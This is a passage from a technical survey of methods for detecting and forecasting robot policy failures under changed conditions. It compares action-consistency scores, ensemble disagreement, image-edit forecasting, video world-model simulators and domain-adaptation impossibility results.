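J_after − J_before = 1/(1 − γ) × average of [Q(s, a_after) − Q(s, a_before)].

Here Q is the action-value function from before the change, a_before is the action the policy would have taken in state s with its ordinary observation, and a_after is the action it takes with the altered one. The average covers the states the robot visits after the change, with later visits discounted. For a small change, each difference is roughly a product:

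change in value ≈ (how steeply Q varies with the action) × (how far the action moves).

A monitor that uses only the policy's actions can at best measure the second factor. It needs both, as the example of a hypothetical arm that picks up objects shows.

| Change | Grasp moves by | Task tolerates | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New lamp, picking up a mug | 5 mm | 10 mm | Success |
| New lamp, picking up a key | 5 mm | 2 mm | Failure |
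| New wallpaper, picking up a key | 0 mm | 2 mm | Success |
| Heavier mug | 0 mm | 10 mm | The mug slips |

The grasp moves equally far in the first two rows, so its movement alone can't distinguish the harmless case from the harmful one. The tolerance alone can't either, because the key needs the same precision under the lamp and in front of the wallpaper. In the last row, the added weight changes the dynamics but not the observation, so the robot fails even though both factors look fine. If a change affects both the dynamics and the observation, the loss is the sum of this formula and the earlier one for dynamics, with both averages taken over the states visited after the change.

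The product is only a guide, because a good policy already chooses an action near the maximum of Q, where the slope is close to zero. The first-order estimate would therefore imply that no movement matters. But for the mug, Q is flat for 10 millimetres and then drops. A monitor would need the difference in Q itself and would have to know what the policy would have done with an ordinary image of the same scene.

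Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, prove a worst-case version of the argument. If an adversary alters the observations but not the surroundings, the value lost in any state is at most

2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] × (largest reward) × (largest shift in the action distribution).

The shift is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of actions. If the actions don't shift, the policy's return doesn't fall. But the bound replaces the first factor with a constant large enough to cover the most delicate moment of any task. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the constant is 182. If the policy's grasps vary with a standard deviation of 10 millimetres and their average moves by 5 millimetres, the total variation distance is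 0.20 and the bound allows a loss of up to 36, although the return can't exceed 10.

*Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising* (2022) adds a limit based on the observation alone. If the policy's output changes at a bounded rate with its input, a small error in the observation can do only limited harm. Both results are upper limits on harm, so in principle they can show that a change is harmless, but not that it is harmful. Zhang, Chen and colleagues also exclude changes to physical properties such as mass, so their theorem doesn't cover the heavier mug.

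### Entropy, an early attempt

The simplest score based on actions is the entropy of the policy's action probabilities. Sedlmeier, Müller and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Entropy for Out-of-Distribution Classification*, expected training to lower entropy in states the policy had visited, so high entropy would indicate a new state.

One study trained 40 policies on CoinRun, a platform game, using four levels for each policy, and kept the eight that reached the maximum return. It then tested whether the entropy of each policy's actions could separate states in the training levels from states in new levels. The median AUROC was only 0.63, with a range of 0.52 to 0.76 across the eight policies. Snapshots of the same policies taken after their first training update did better, with a median of 0.74.

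That result is odd, because a policy that has barely begun to learn can't know which situations it will later handle well. Sedlmeier and colleagues suggest that the network first learns general features of the scene and later concentrates on those that affect play. If so, the finished policy may have scored worse partly because it ignored irrelevant differences, as a detector of harmful shifts should. We can't tell from this experiment, because every new level counted as a positive case whether or not the policy could complete it.

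### Plans that contradict each other

Many newer policies plan a short sequence of actions, carry out the first part and then plan again. If a policy plans 16 actions and executes eight, the second half of the old plan covers the same moments as the first half of the new one. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024) compare these overlapping halves in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*. Their score, STAC (statistical measures of temporal action consistency), rises when successive plans conflict.

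Two plans can also differ for a harmless reason, for example because an obstacle can be passed on either side and the policy samples its route at random. STAC therefore samples a batch of plans each time and compares the batches. One of its distance measures is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), whose square is

(average similarity within the old batch) + (average similarity within the new batch) − 2 × (average similarity between the batches).

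Let two plans have a similarity of 1 if they take the same side and 0 otherwise. If half the plans in each batch go left and half go right, the result is 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0. If the policy then settles on the left, so that all the new plans go left, it is 0.5 + 1 − 1 = 0.5. If all the old plans go left and all the new ones go right, it is 1 + 1 − 0 = 2. Successful runs also include moments when the policy settles on a route, so a threshold calibrated on those runs allows for the increase this causes.

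STAC adds up the distances over the run so far, so it can catch slight but constant jitter. It sets its threshold from the totals of successful runs, with the usual conformal limit on false alarms.

In the most informative test, two simulated mobile arms had to close a box of unfamiliar size. The policy succeeded 41% of the time, compared with 91% for ordinary boxes.

| Score | Failures caught | Successes flagged |
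|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the policy's embeddings to successful runs | 100% | 100% |
| Variance of the sampled actions | 28% | 0% |
| STAC with MMD | 99% | 7% |
| Denoising loss | 100% | 6% |

The embedding score and two versions based on general-purpose image networks flagged every successful run, while STAC flagged almost none. Failed runs last longer, which can inflate any running total. But Agia and colleagues added up all the scores in the same way, so if duration were the main signal, the variance score would have caught more than 28% of the failures.

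The denoising loss, which measures how well the policy's network can remove noise added to the policy's own planned actions, did at least as well as STAC here. But when the robot had to push a T-shaped object, a task with many equally good routes, only STAC reached a balanced accuracy above 90%. Embedding similarity also did well in that task, probably because the objects that looked unfamiliar were the ones the policy failed on.

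Agia and colleagues designed STAC to detect failures as they happen, not to predict them. Some later monitors try to warn before the failure. In *LM-X* (2026), the policy also predicts the variance of its own actions. The alarm responds to a sudden rise in that variance, because a delicate insertion can keep the variance high for a while and still succeed. On seven real tasks, with the threshold set to flag 10% of successful runs, the alarm came an average of 1.54 seconds before failure. The paper does not treat the variance or its rise as a probability of failure.

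*VLA-FAIL* (2026) measures how much overlapping plans disagree and divides the result by the speed of movement, presumably because fast motion produces larger differences. It also raises an alarm if a second score is too high, since no single score covers every kind of failure.

A robot can respond to an erratic plan by correcting its action instead of stopping. *EVE* (Ali, Patlin and colleagues, 2025) uses STAC's score to decide when to query slow vision-language models, which then suggest corrections to the action. On four simulated tasks, this raised average success from 72.2% to 76.2%. A false alarm in such a system takes some computing time and perhaps causes an unnecessary correction, so the threshold can be lower than for an emergency stop.

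### Testing which parts of the image move the arm

STAC doesn't reveal what made the plans change. Hancock, Ren and Majumdar (2024), in *Run-time Observation Interventions Make Vision-Language-Action Models More Visually Robust*, measure the link between image and action directly. Their method, BYOVLA, has four steps:

1. Ask a vision-language model which objects and background areas are irrelevant to the instruction.
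2. Blur one irrelevant object, or add noise to one background area, and let the policy plan again.
3. Compute the average distance between the planned gripper movements for the original and altered images.
4. If this distance is at least 2 millimetres for an object or 1 millimetre for a background area, paint over the object or recolour the area before the policy acts.

With K sampled plans of T actions each, the distance in the third step is

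Δ = (1/KT) × sum over all plans and actions of |a − ã|,

where a is a planned movement for the original image and ã is the matching one for the altered image.

The VLA Octo put a carrot on a plate in 67% of trials in a tidy toy kitchen. Adding five irrelevant objects lowered its success rate by 40%, although the carrot's position varied by less than the width of the open gripper. BYOVLA restored the original rate, but painting over every irrelevant object did not, perhaps because Octo was trained on cluttered scenes and the heavily edited image resembled them less. With OpenVLA, both approaches recovered 20 to 25 percentage points, so only Octo clearly benefited from the sensitivity test.

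Of the two factors, BYOVLA measures how far the action moves and replaces the task's tolerance with a fixed threshold. Hancock and colleagues first set the threshold at 5 millimetres, which a quarter of the objects in 60 recorded scenes exceeded, and lowered it to 2 millimetres after a few trials in their own kitchen. The threshold reflects how much plans usually move, not how much movement a task with a carrot or a key allows. Octo also samples its plans at random, so Δ is above zero even if the blurred object has no influence on them.

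The method checks only irrelevant regions, so it can't reveal a problem with the carrot itself. Each check takes about two seconds with Octo, and in most trials the experimenters ran it only once, at the start. They did not test it as an alarm, so we don't know how often a Δ above the threshold would have coincided with a failure. They suggest conformal prediction as a better way to set the threshold.

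### Disagreement between two copies of a policy

If two networks learn from the same data and still plan different actions, the data probably didn't determine what to do. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* uses this idea to define a score called velocity-field disagreement (VFD). VFD applies to policies that use flow matching to turn random noise into a plan in small steps. At each step, the network outputs a velocity, which is the direction and rate at which the unfinished plan should change.

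Let s run from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (a finished plan), and let u¹ and u² be the velocities of two such policies. The paper proves that the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their distributions of plans is

KL = ∫₀¹ s/(1 − s) × E‖u¹ − u²‖² ds,

where E averages over the first policy's unfinished plans at stage s. While the robot works, the monitor approximates this with

VFD = average over noise samples of Σ_k [s_k/(1 − s_k)] × Δs_k × ‖v¹(x_k, o) − v²(x_k, o)‖².

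Here o is the observation, x_k is the unfinished plan at stage s_k, Δs_k is the distance to the next stage, and v¹ and v² are the outputs of the policy in use and of a second copy. The weight is 0.25 at s = 0.2 and 4 at s = 0.8, so the same disagreement counts 16 times as much when the plan is nearly finished as it does early on.

VFD avoids a weakness of entropy. If half of each copy's plans go left and half go right, the entropy is high but the disagreement between the copies is zero.

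The divergence measures the gap between the two copies' actions relative to the policy's own spread, rather than to the task's tolerance. Suppose the two copies aim 5 millimetres apart and each copy's grasps are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 millimetres. The divergence is then 5²/(2 × 2²) = 3.1. If the standard deviation is 10 millimetres, it is 0.125. That spread may be a rough substitute for tolerance, since people who demonstrate a task probably vary their movements more where precision matters less, but the paper does not test that.

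### Actions against novelty

The same paper compares VFD with four other scores on identical runs: STAC, action-chunk entropy, and the novelty scores logpZO and RND-OE. The simulated runs used six kinds of change, such as new camera positions, lighting and backgrounds. The 152 real runs involved placing a bowl, stacking bowls and putting a Lego brick in a drawer, with unfamiliar objects such as fruit or a pan in the background. The experimenters set every threshold at the 90% quantile of the highest scores in ordinary successful runs. Each table cell shows the share of failures caught, then the share of successes flagged.

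| Score | Camera changes | All six simulated changes | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| RND-OE | 100%, 78% | 99%, 65% | 98%, 60% |
| logpZO | 99%, 68% | 99%, 63% | 90%, 51% |
| STAC | 72%, 37% | 65%, 25% | 4%, 17% |
| Action-chunk entropy | 73%, 26% | 75%, 25% | 22%, 15% |
| VFD | 90%, 46% | 92%, 34% | 60%, 13% |

On the real robot, VFD cleared 87% of successes, compared with 49% for logpZO and 40% for RND-OE. This supports the idea that a policy's actions are a better sign of harm than unfamiliar images are.

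VFD is still sensitive to harmless novelty. It flagged 34% of the successful simulated runs, although its threshold was meant to flag about 10%. Judging by the two factors, one reason may be that two copies can disagree about a grasp even when either version would work.

VFD had the highest balanced accuracy for five of the six simulated changes. The exception was camera changes, where action-chunk entropy scored 0.73 and VFD scored 0.72. In the drawer task, VFD detected only 30% of failures, and its balanced accuracy of 0.60 was below those of logpZO (0.71) and RND-OE (0.67). Over all three real tasks, VFD scored 0.73 and logpZO scored 0.70, but with 67 failures and 85 successes, a gap that small could be due to chance.

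On the real robot, the novelty scores also raised correct alarms much earlier, after about 15% of the longest run for each task, compared with 51% for VFD. On a measure that rewards early detection, logpZO scored 0.64, RND-OE 0.61 and VFD 0.58. Part of this speed is of little use, because a score that flags an unfamiliar scene at the start will count as an early detection in every run that later fails.

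If 10 of 100 real runs fail, the rates in the table imply that VFD would catch six failures and interrupt about 12 successful runs, while logpZO would catch nine and interrupt about 46. An operator would therefore do better with logpZO if a missed failure is more than about 11 times as bad as an unnecessary stop.

STAC scored 4% on the real robot in the newer comparison, but 80% in the original paper, where a robot pushed a chair and failed ten times. The policies and tasks were different. The newer comparison also seems to have checked each distance separately instead of adding them up, so it may have missed the slight but persistent jitter that the running total is meant to catch.

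Every simulated change hurt the policy's performance. It succeeded in 79% of unaltered runs and in 34% to 64% of altered runs, depending on the change. As with FIPER, the results therefore don't show how often VFD would raise an alarm under a harmless shift.

The second network increases the time per plan from 170 to about 260 milliseconds. With four networks, balanced accuracy on the real robot rose from 0.73 to 0.78, but planning took 2.5 times as long as with the policy alone. Adding random noise to a copy of the policy's own weights produces a second network without extra training, and this version scored 0.68. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) similarly measures how much the actions change under small, structured changes to the weights.

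VFD can also be computed from the first image, before the robot moves. In a test of three policies on ten long simulated tasks, success rates tended to be lower on tasks with higher disagreement, with rank correlations of 0.71, 0.53 and 0.44. This is evidence about which tasks a policy has learned, but it doesn't show which changes in its surroundings do harm. According to the paper, a scene may look simple and still be hard, for example because of complicated contact between objects.

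### Confident, consistent and wrong

All these scores measure variation between sampled actions, successive plans, altered images or copies of the network. A policy that keeps repeating a wrong action may show none of this variation. It might put an object in the wrong place, drift away from the task, or stop moving, which makes its plans perfectly consistent.

Agia and colleagues tested STAC on changes that mostly caused failures of this kind, and it caught only 44% of the failures. Their full system, Sentinel, therefore adds a vision-language model that assesses whether the robot is making progress, given a video of the run, a description of the task, the time elapsed and the time limit. Together the two monitors caught 93% of the failures, with a 7% increase in the false alarm rate. In the chair test, Sentinel caught all ten failures and raised a false alarm on one of the ten successes.

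The video was essential, because when the model was given only a single image of the box-closing task, it classified every run as a failure, including the successful ones. Its replies took 14 seconds on average in 2024. A faster model would remove only part of the delay, because a lack of progress takes time to become visible. Sentinel catches these failures by monitoring the task rather than the policy's actions, so it gives much less early warning.

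Using several networks doesn't solve the problem either. The copies in the VFD experiments started from the same pretrained model and learned from the same data, so they can make the same mistake. If every demonstration had the bowl on the left, both copies might reach left when the bowl is on the right.

Changed instructions would have been a good test of this, but the comparison left out runs with altered instructions because the simulated policy succeeded in only 6% of them. That is too few successes to estimate false alarms reliably, but the many failures could still have shown how often each score missed one. In a separate experiment, VFD rose as the experimenters reworded the instructions more heavily, so at least some of these failures might have been detectable. Others might not be if the policy ignores the new instruction, as π0.5 did when the instruction named a different fruit.

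Some harmful changes don't prompt the policy to act differently. The heavier mug looks like the old one, so the grasp, the successive plans and the agreement between copies can all stay the same until the mug slips. These scores miss the wind in the drone trials for the same reason.

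## Can the drop in performance be forecast before the robot meets the change?

The monitors described so far work only once the robot is in the changed conditions. An engineer choosing where to install a robot, or which training data to collect next, would rather know beforehand which changes will make it perform worse. *Predictive Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) presents RoboART, a method for predicting the drop in performance without running the robot in the new conditions. RoboART edits photographs of the robot's ordinary workspace to show a new condition and estimates how often the policy would fail under it.

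### From edited photographs to a failure rate

RoboART has four steps:

1. Take camera images from the start of ordinary episodes and describe a change in words, such as a red table or a person standing nearby. An image-editing model, Imagen 3, makes four edited versions of each image.
2. Ask a vision-language model whether any of the four shows the change correctly. Keep the best one, or discard the image if none is good enough.
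3. Feed each edited image to the policy's network and record its embedding. Measure how far this embedding is from those of ordinary training images.
4. Flag the image if the distance exceeds a threshold τ. The share of flagged images is the predicted failure rate.

The distance for an edited image o is

s(o) = average over the k nearest training images of (1 − cos θ_i),

where θ_i is the angle between the embedding of o and that of training image i. Each term is 0 if the two embeddings point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. The forecast is then

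predicted success rate = 1 − (flagged edited images / all edited images).

This is a novelty score with an unusual threshold. RoboART sets the threshold τ so that the share of ordinary images scoring above it matches the policy's known failure rate in ordinary conditions. It uses the conformal threshold described earlier, with that failure rate as the permitted false alarm rate. For n held-out ordinary images and a success rate R in ordinary conditions, τ is the score at position (n + 1)R, rounded up, when the scores are sorted from lowest to highest.

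Suppose a policy normally succeeds 65% of the time and the engineer has 70 held-out ordinary images. Since 71 × 0.65 = 46.15, τ is the 47th lowest score, and 23 of the 70 images (33%) score above it. The engineer then makes 100 edited images with a person near the table and 100 with a higher table. If 38 of the images with the person score above τ, the predicted success rate is 62%, slightly below normal. If 88 of the images with the higher table score above τ, the predicted success rate is 12%.

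The flagged images need not be the ones on which the policy would fail. The engineer makes the flagging rate match the failure rate in ordinary conditions, and RoboART assumes that the two will also match elsewhere. That assumption can produce odd forecasts. If the scores are normally distributed and a new table colour raises them all by one standard deviation, the forecast success rate falls from 65% to 27% for one policy, but from 98% to 85% for another. The method gives no reason why the same shift should lower one policy's success rate by 38 points and the other's by 13.

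Editing an image has an advantage over comparing photographs of two real rooms, because it is meant to change only one thing. If the score barely moves, that thing probably has little effect on the policy's network, so RoboART can identify some harmless changes. A large movement is harder to interpret, since the features may also shift after a harmless change, like the slight recolouring in Majumdar's experiment. RoboART can identify hardly any helpful changes, because the forecast is unlikely to rise much above the normal success rate unless the edited images look more typical of the training data than the originals.

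### Twelve conditions on a real arm

Majumdar and colleagues tested the forecasts on a robot arm that grasps objects from a table. They trained two policies on over 3,000 demonstrations. One is a standard diffusion policy, which plans the arm's movements by removing noise from a random plan. The other is a hybrid that switches to a motion planner when the arm is far from any object. Both succeeded in about 65% of 30 ordinary trials.

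The twelve altered conditions were red, green and blue light, red, green and blue table surfaces, two rubbish bins, a laptop, a candle, a person close to the table, and a different table height. Each policy ran at least 20 episodes in each condition, for a total of more than 500 trials.

RoboART correctly predicted that changing the table's height would reduce the policy's performance far more than having a person nearby, even though the demonstrations already included many object positions. Changing the height by a few centimetres cut the success rate from about 65% to about 10%, while a person nearby made little difference.

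The next table gives the average gap between predicted and measured success rates, and the Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 if the predicted and measured orders are identical. The last two rows are for predictions made with about 20 real photographs per condition instead of the edited images.

| | Hybrid policy | Diffusion policy |
|---|---|---|
| Edited images, average error | 0.10 | 0.19 |
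| Edited images, rank correlation | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Real images, average error | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Real images, rank correlation | 0.6 | 0.8 |

Majumdar and colleagues consider the errors roughly in the range of noise for 20 trials. That is reasonable for an error of 0.10 but less convincing for 0.19. Even if the true success rate is 50%, where sampling noise is largest, a rate measured over 20 trials is off by only about 0.09 on average. The normal success rate, measured over 30 trials, is also uncertain. It could plausibly lie between 47% and 79%, and an error in it would shift all twelve forecasts in the same direction.

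For the hybrid policy, the forecasts were unexpectedly worse with real photographs than with edited ones. Majumdar and colleagues point out that they had a fifth as many real images. But chance errors from 20 images and 20 trials should average at most about 0.13, so the small sample doesn't fully explain an error of 0.20, and some of the accuracy with edited images may have been luck.

Some of it may also come from the choice of settings. An engineer must choose k and how many training images to compare against. Across the combinations Majumdar and colleagues tried, the hybrid policy's average error ranged from 0.10 to 0.23 and its rank correlation from 0.49 to 0.79. The headline result uses the combination with the lowest error, which an engineer can't identify without trials in the new conditions.

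In the real-photograph test of the diffusion policy, the usual threshold flagged most images in the altered conditions, so Majumdar and colleagues made a further correction. They recalculated the threshold as if the policy normally succeeded 80% of the time instead of 65%. An engineer could not justify this correction without first seeing how the policy performs.

### Collecting data where the forecast is worst

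Even if the predicted rates are rough, the ranking can show where extra training data might help. For the hybrid policy, RoboART predicted the lowest success under blue light, on a blue table and at the changed height. Majumdar and colleagues collected roughly 100 demonstrations, or about an hour of data, in each of these conditions and continued training with one part new data to four parts old.

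Success rose to between two and seven times its earlier level in the three conditions, and to between two and five times under the other colours of light and table, for which no new data had been collected. Performance in ordinary conditions also improved.

The extra data helped, but we can't tell how much the forecast contributed, because the experiment didn't include a comparison with data collected in randomly chosen conditions. Three hours of those demonstrations might also have helped, particularly since training on blue carried over to red and green. Nakamura and colleagues' test of regret for self-driving cars did include retraining on random scenarios.

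### What an edited first image leaves out

RoboART uses only the first images of an episode, so it can't forecast harm from something that becomes visible later, such as the twisted rope in the FIPER experiments. It also can't forecast harm from changes in weight or friction, because image editing can't show them. Majumdar and colleagues suggest physics simulation for these cases, though a simulator's images often differ a lot from a real camera's.

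Visible changes can also be hard to draw correctly. The lighting edits recolour the scene but leave the shadows unchanged. The editor alters the images from the robot's overhead and wrist cameras separately, so a new bin may have a different shape or position in each. The instructions for adding the bins and candle also prohibited covering any objects on the table, but in the real trials the bins and candle partly hid some objects. The edited scenes may therefore have been easier than the real ones.

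Majumdar and colleagues simulated a higher table by enlarging the part of the image that contains the table. This requires someone to work out beforehand how a higher table would look to the camera. Their published instruction for this edit also includes recolouring the table surface, so part of the predicted drop may come from the new colour.

The largest gap is that the tester has to think of a condition, such as a different table height, before testing it. *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) automates the search for changes in object shape that make a policy fail. It starts with objects that the policy can handle in simulation and repeatedly deforms them slightly until the policy's success rate drops sharply. The search reached severe failures in fewer rounds when a vision-language model chose which parts to deform than when people did. The deformed shapes also caused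 problems in trials with a real arm. However, an engineer still has to decide to vary shape.

### Letting the policy act in a generated video

RoboART forecasts performance without examining the actions the policy would take. A more direct method is to run the policy inside a world model that generates video. The policy chooses each movement based on the generated images, the model generates the next images, and this repeats until the episode ends.

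In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, the Gemini Robotics Team at Google DeepMind (2025) built a simulator by fine-tuning the video model Veo 2 on robot data. To create a new condition, they edited the overhead image, and a second version of Veo 2 generated the three other camera views to match. The policy then acted for eight seconds of generated video, and a person judged whether it succeeded. To check the forecasts, the team rebuilt the edited scenes with real objects. The project used more than 1,600 real trials across ordinary and altered scenes.

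The team tested four kinds of change: a coloured cloth on the table, a small soft toy, a large soft toy, and an unfamiliar object that the robot had to handle. For their strongest policy, the simulator correctly predicted that the toys would reduce performance the least, the cloth more, and the unfamiliar object the most. The correlation between predicted and real success was 0.86.

They also report a mean maximum rank violation of 0.06. For each condition, this measure takes the largest real difference in success rate between it and any condition that the simulator ranks on the wrong side of it, then averages these differences over all conditions. With four conditions, 0.06 could mean that the simulator swapped two whose real success rates were 12 percentage points apart.

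Four kinds of change are too few for a firm conclusion. If predicted and real success rates were unrelated and normally distributed, four pairs would still give a correlation of 0.86 or more about 7% of the time. Correlation also ignores the size of the drop. If a simulator predicts success rates of 20%, 15% and 10% when the real ones are 80%, 60% and 40%, the correlation is perfect, but the predicted drop is 10 points and the real one is 40. The Gemini Robotics Team found that their simulator's success rates were lower than the real ones, so an engineer can't compare the simulated rates directly with a tolerance.

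The generated videos show how a policy fails, which an embedding distance can't. When told to put a pink brush in a bowl, the policy often reached for a familiar banana instead. In another scene, it closed a laptop that had scissors lying on it, and it did the same when the team recreated the scene with real objects.

### Ranking policies is an easier test

Most other work on video simulators tests whether they can rank policies, not whether they can forecast the effect of a change. *PlayWorld* (2026) compares policies with different designs and training data, *ProWorld* (2026) compares three policies on four tasks, and *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) compares six policies over 90 matched sessions. All three use real robots as the reference. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) instead tests seven world models against a physics simulator, with five policies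 on each of 20 two-armed tasks.

| Test | What varies | Correlation of success rates |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics Team | Four kinds of change, one policy | 0.86 |
| *PlayWorld* | Policies and tasks | 0.88 |
| *ProWorld* | Policies and tasks | 0.95 |
| *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* | Policies | 0.98 |
| Zhang and colleagues, seven models | Policies, within each task | −0.31 to 0.60 |

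The models and robots differ, but part of the gap probably comes from how the correlation was calculated. If a test combines several tasks, a simulator can get a high correlation just by predicting which tasks are easier. Zhang and colleagues calculated the correlation separately for each task, which removes this effect. Rerunning the physics simulator gave 0.94 by the same calculation, so chance differences between runs can't explain the low correlations.

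The 0.98 was also measured on an easier problem than forecasting. That world model receives the first image and the policy's whole sequence of actions, so the policy never has to react to a generated image. *DreamTrue* (2026) likewise generates videos from complete action sequences that a policy has carried out in a simulator. If the actions come from a finished episode, the robot met the change before the prediction was made.

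A correct ranking of policies in ordinary conditions also does not guarantee a correct one after a change. Wang and colleagues tested six policies in *IndustrialVLA-Bench*. Xiaomi-Robotics-0 had the highest average in unaltered conditions, but its success fell to 74% under the altered ones and to 40% when only the camera moved.

### Predicted drops are usually too small

Zhang and colleagues also tested directly whether world models can forecast a drop in performance. They moved, rotated or resized an object in small steps and looked for pairs of neighbouring conditions where a policy's success rate differed by at least 30 percentage points. They kept 60 such pairs, measured the success rates again with fresh runs, and checked whether each world model reproduced the difference.

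The models understated the change in 400 of 420 comparisons (95%). The best model for each kind of change identified the worse condition in 69% of pairs for position, 59% for orientation and 76% for size. Rerunning the physics simulator identified it in at least 95% of pairs. In one task, turning a bottle by a further 20 degrees cut a policy's success from 100% to 0%. Of the seven models, four predicted an improvement, one predicted no change and two predicted a fall of only 20 percentage points.

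Every pair involved a large change in success, so this test, like those of FIPER and VFD, leaves false alarms about harmless changes unmeasured.

The errors probably come partly from training data that contain mostly successes. *MiraBench* (2026) describes a recorded episode in which a robot fails to lift a milk carton, but the generated video shows a clean lift. *GroundedDream* (2026) finds that two world models overestimate success most for the weakest policies. This bias would make the predicted drop too small. Suppose a policy's success falls from 90% to 40%, but the simulator predicts 92% before the change and 75% after it. The predicted drop is 17 points instead of 50, so with a tolerance of 20 points, the change would be classed as harmless.

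Training on failures helps, but it can easily overcorrect. In *World Models Dream of Success* (2026), adding new failures to the training data lowered a model's optimism by 12.4 percentage points, but the model then gave lower values to successful actions as well as failing ones. A simulator that predicts failure more often can match the average failure rate without being any better at recognising which changes cause failure.

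Judging the videos adds another source of error. In *RoboWorld* (2026), an automated judge gave success or near-success scores to videos in which almost nothing had moved. The Gemini Robotics Team avoided this by using human judges, but that makes testing hundreds of conditions expensive.

Even with better videos and better judges, the heavier mug would go undetected, because the world model can only generate a mug that behaves like those in its training videos, unless the engineer supplies the weight some other way.

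## Can harm be recognised at all without observing outcomes?

Most of the monitors described so far fail to detect wind and the heavier mug. Better cameras or larger networks would not necessarily fix this, because there is a general argument that some harm is undetectable without observing outcomes.

### Two worlds with the same inputs

A hypothetical drone fails on 5% of its flights in still air and on 45% in a crosswind that pushes it off course. Like the drone in the fan experiment, it has only a depth camera. The camera cannot detect wind, so its images before take-off have the same distribution in both conditions.

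A monitor is a rule that turns those images into an alarm or no alarm. If it raises an alarm for a share *a* of the images in still air, it raises one for the same share in the wind. Its false alarm rate is *a* and its miss rate is 1 − *a*. These always add up to 1, so the monitor does no better than one that raises alarms at random. Estimating the failure rate has the same problem, because any estimate based on the images has the same distribution in still air and in wind. A single fixed answer is therefore wrong by at least 20 percentage points in one of the two conditions.

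More computation on the images doesn't help distinguish the two worlds. The policy's activations, its planned actions, its value estimates and a vision-language model's description of the scene are all computed from those images, so they also have the same distribution in both.

If the inputs differ slightly, the limit is less strict. For any rule,

false alarm rate + miss rate ≥ 1 − TV,

where TV is the total variation distance between the two distributions of inputs. Suppose the wind stirs up a little dust, which makes the distance 0.1 for a single image. The two error rates then add up to at least 0.9. With ten independent images, this limit drops to 0.9¹⁰, or 0.35, so even a faint trace of the wind might be enough if the monitor can collect it for long enough.

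The argument applies to a particular set of inputs at a particular time, and an engineer can add inputs or run the check later. A wind gauge would distinguish the two worlds before take-off. After take-off, a monitor could also compare the drone's position with the planned path. By then the drone would have met the wind, but it might not have hit anything.

### A mug of unfamiliar weight

An extra sensor may solve only part of the problem. Suppose a robot arm has lifted many empty 300-gram mugs and now reaches for one that looks the same from the side but is full of coins and weighs 900 grams. Until the lift begins, the camera image, joint positions and planned grasp are the same as for an empty mug, so no monitor can tell the two apart. A force sensor in the wrist can detect the difference as soon as the arm starts to lift.

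The sensor shows that the mug is heavy, but not whether the grip will hold. If the arm has never lifted 900 grams, its recorded data again fit two possibilities. The fingers may have enough friction, or the mug may slip when the arm speeds up, and the force reading is the same either way. The monitor can recognise that the weight is new, but to recognise harm it needs outcomes from similar weights or an assumption, such as a friction model that predicts how much the grip can hold.

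The robot could also test its grip and observe the outcome with little risk of damage. If it lifted the mug one centimetre and moved it gently, a weak grip would lead to a small drop instead of a broken mug.

### Two impossibility theorems

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues prove a version of this argument for machine learning in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (2010). A learner receives labelled examples from one distribution and unlabelled examples from another, and has to produce a classifier that works well on the second. For a robot, each example could be what it observes at the start of an episode and the label could be the outcome, which would make the classifier a failure predictor.

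They examine three assumptions that might make this possible:

1. The inputs are similar in the two distributions.
2. At least one classifier of the chosen type does well on both.
3. Any given input has the same chance of each label in both. This is called covariate shift.

Earlier work from 2006 showed that the first two conditions together are enough. Ben-David and colleagues prove that the third cannot replace either of them. Given the third and only one of the first two, every learning method has a case in which, however many examples it receives, it has at least a 50% chance of producing a classifier that is wrong at least half the time.

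A robot arm that lifts mugs can illustrate the proof for the first and third assumptions. Suppose the arm's past mugs weighed 201, 203, 205 grams and so on, and it lifted them all. The new mugs weigh 200, 202, 204 grams and so on. Every range of weights contains about the same share of both groups, so the inputs are similar. No weight occurs in both groups, so the chance of success at a given weight can't have changed. But the past outcomes are consistent both with the arm lifting every new mug and with it dropping them all. Whatever a classifier predicts for the new mugs, its error rates in these two cases add up to 1.

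Nobody would expect the arm to drop every mug that weighs an even number of grams, because one gram can't matter that much. That belief is sensible, but it assumes that outcomes vary smoothly with weight. Without outcomes from the new conditions, a monitor always needs some assumption of this kind.

The 2006 result also limits how much a classifier's error can change:

|new error − old error| ≤ λ + d.

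Here d measures how much the inputs differ, and λ is the lowest total error that a single classifier can achieve over the two distributions. An engineer can estimate d from inputs alone, but λ depends on the new labels. For the drone in the wind, d is zero and λ is large, so estimating d would not warn the engineer of the harm.

### The same images, two failure rates

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) shows that estimating how often an existing policy fails, which is a monitor's job, is not much easier than learning. Even if the engineer perfectly knows the old distribution of inputs and labels and the new distribution of inputs, a method can estimate accuracy correctly for every possible classifier only if assumptions about the shift determine the probability of each label given the input under the new distribution.

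They give an example in which two common assumptions lead to different error rates. In a simpler version, a robot clears tables in a café and grips full mugs more firmly. It guesses from a mug's colour whether the mug is full, treating every dark mug as full, and a wrong guess counts as a failure. In the old café, half the mugs are full, and 90% of the full mugs and 30% of the empty ones are dark, so 60% of all mugs are dark. In a new café, 84% are dark.

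| | Old café | New café owns more dark mugs | New café sells more coffee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark mugs | 60% | 84% | 84% |
| Full mugs | 50% | 65% | 90% |
| Failures | 20% | 23% | 12% |

The middle column shows covariate shift, where a dark mug is as likely to be full as before. The last column shows label shift, where the mix of colours is unchanged among full mugs and among empty ones. The robot sees the same images in both cases, but its failure rate has risen in one and fallen in the other. Podkopaev and Ramdas call the covariate shift and label shift assumptions unverifiable and often unrealistic, since a real change can violate both at once.

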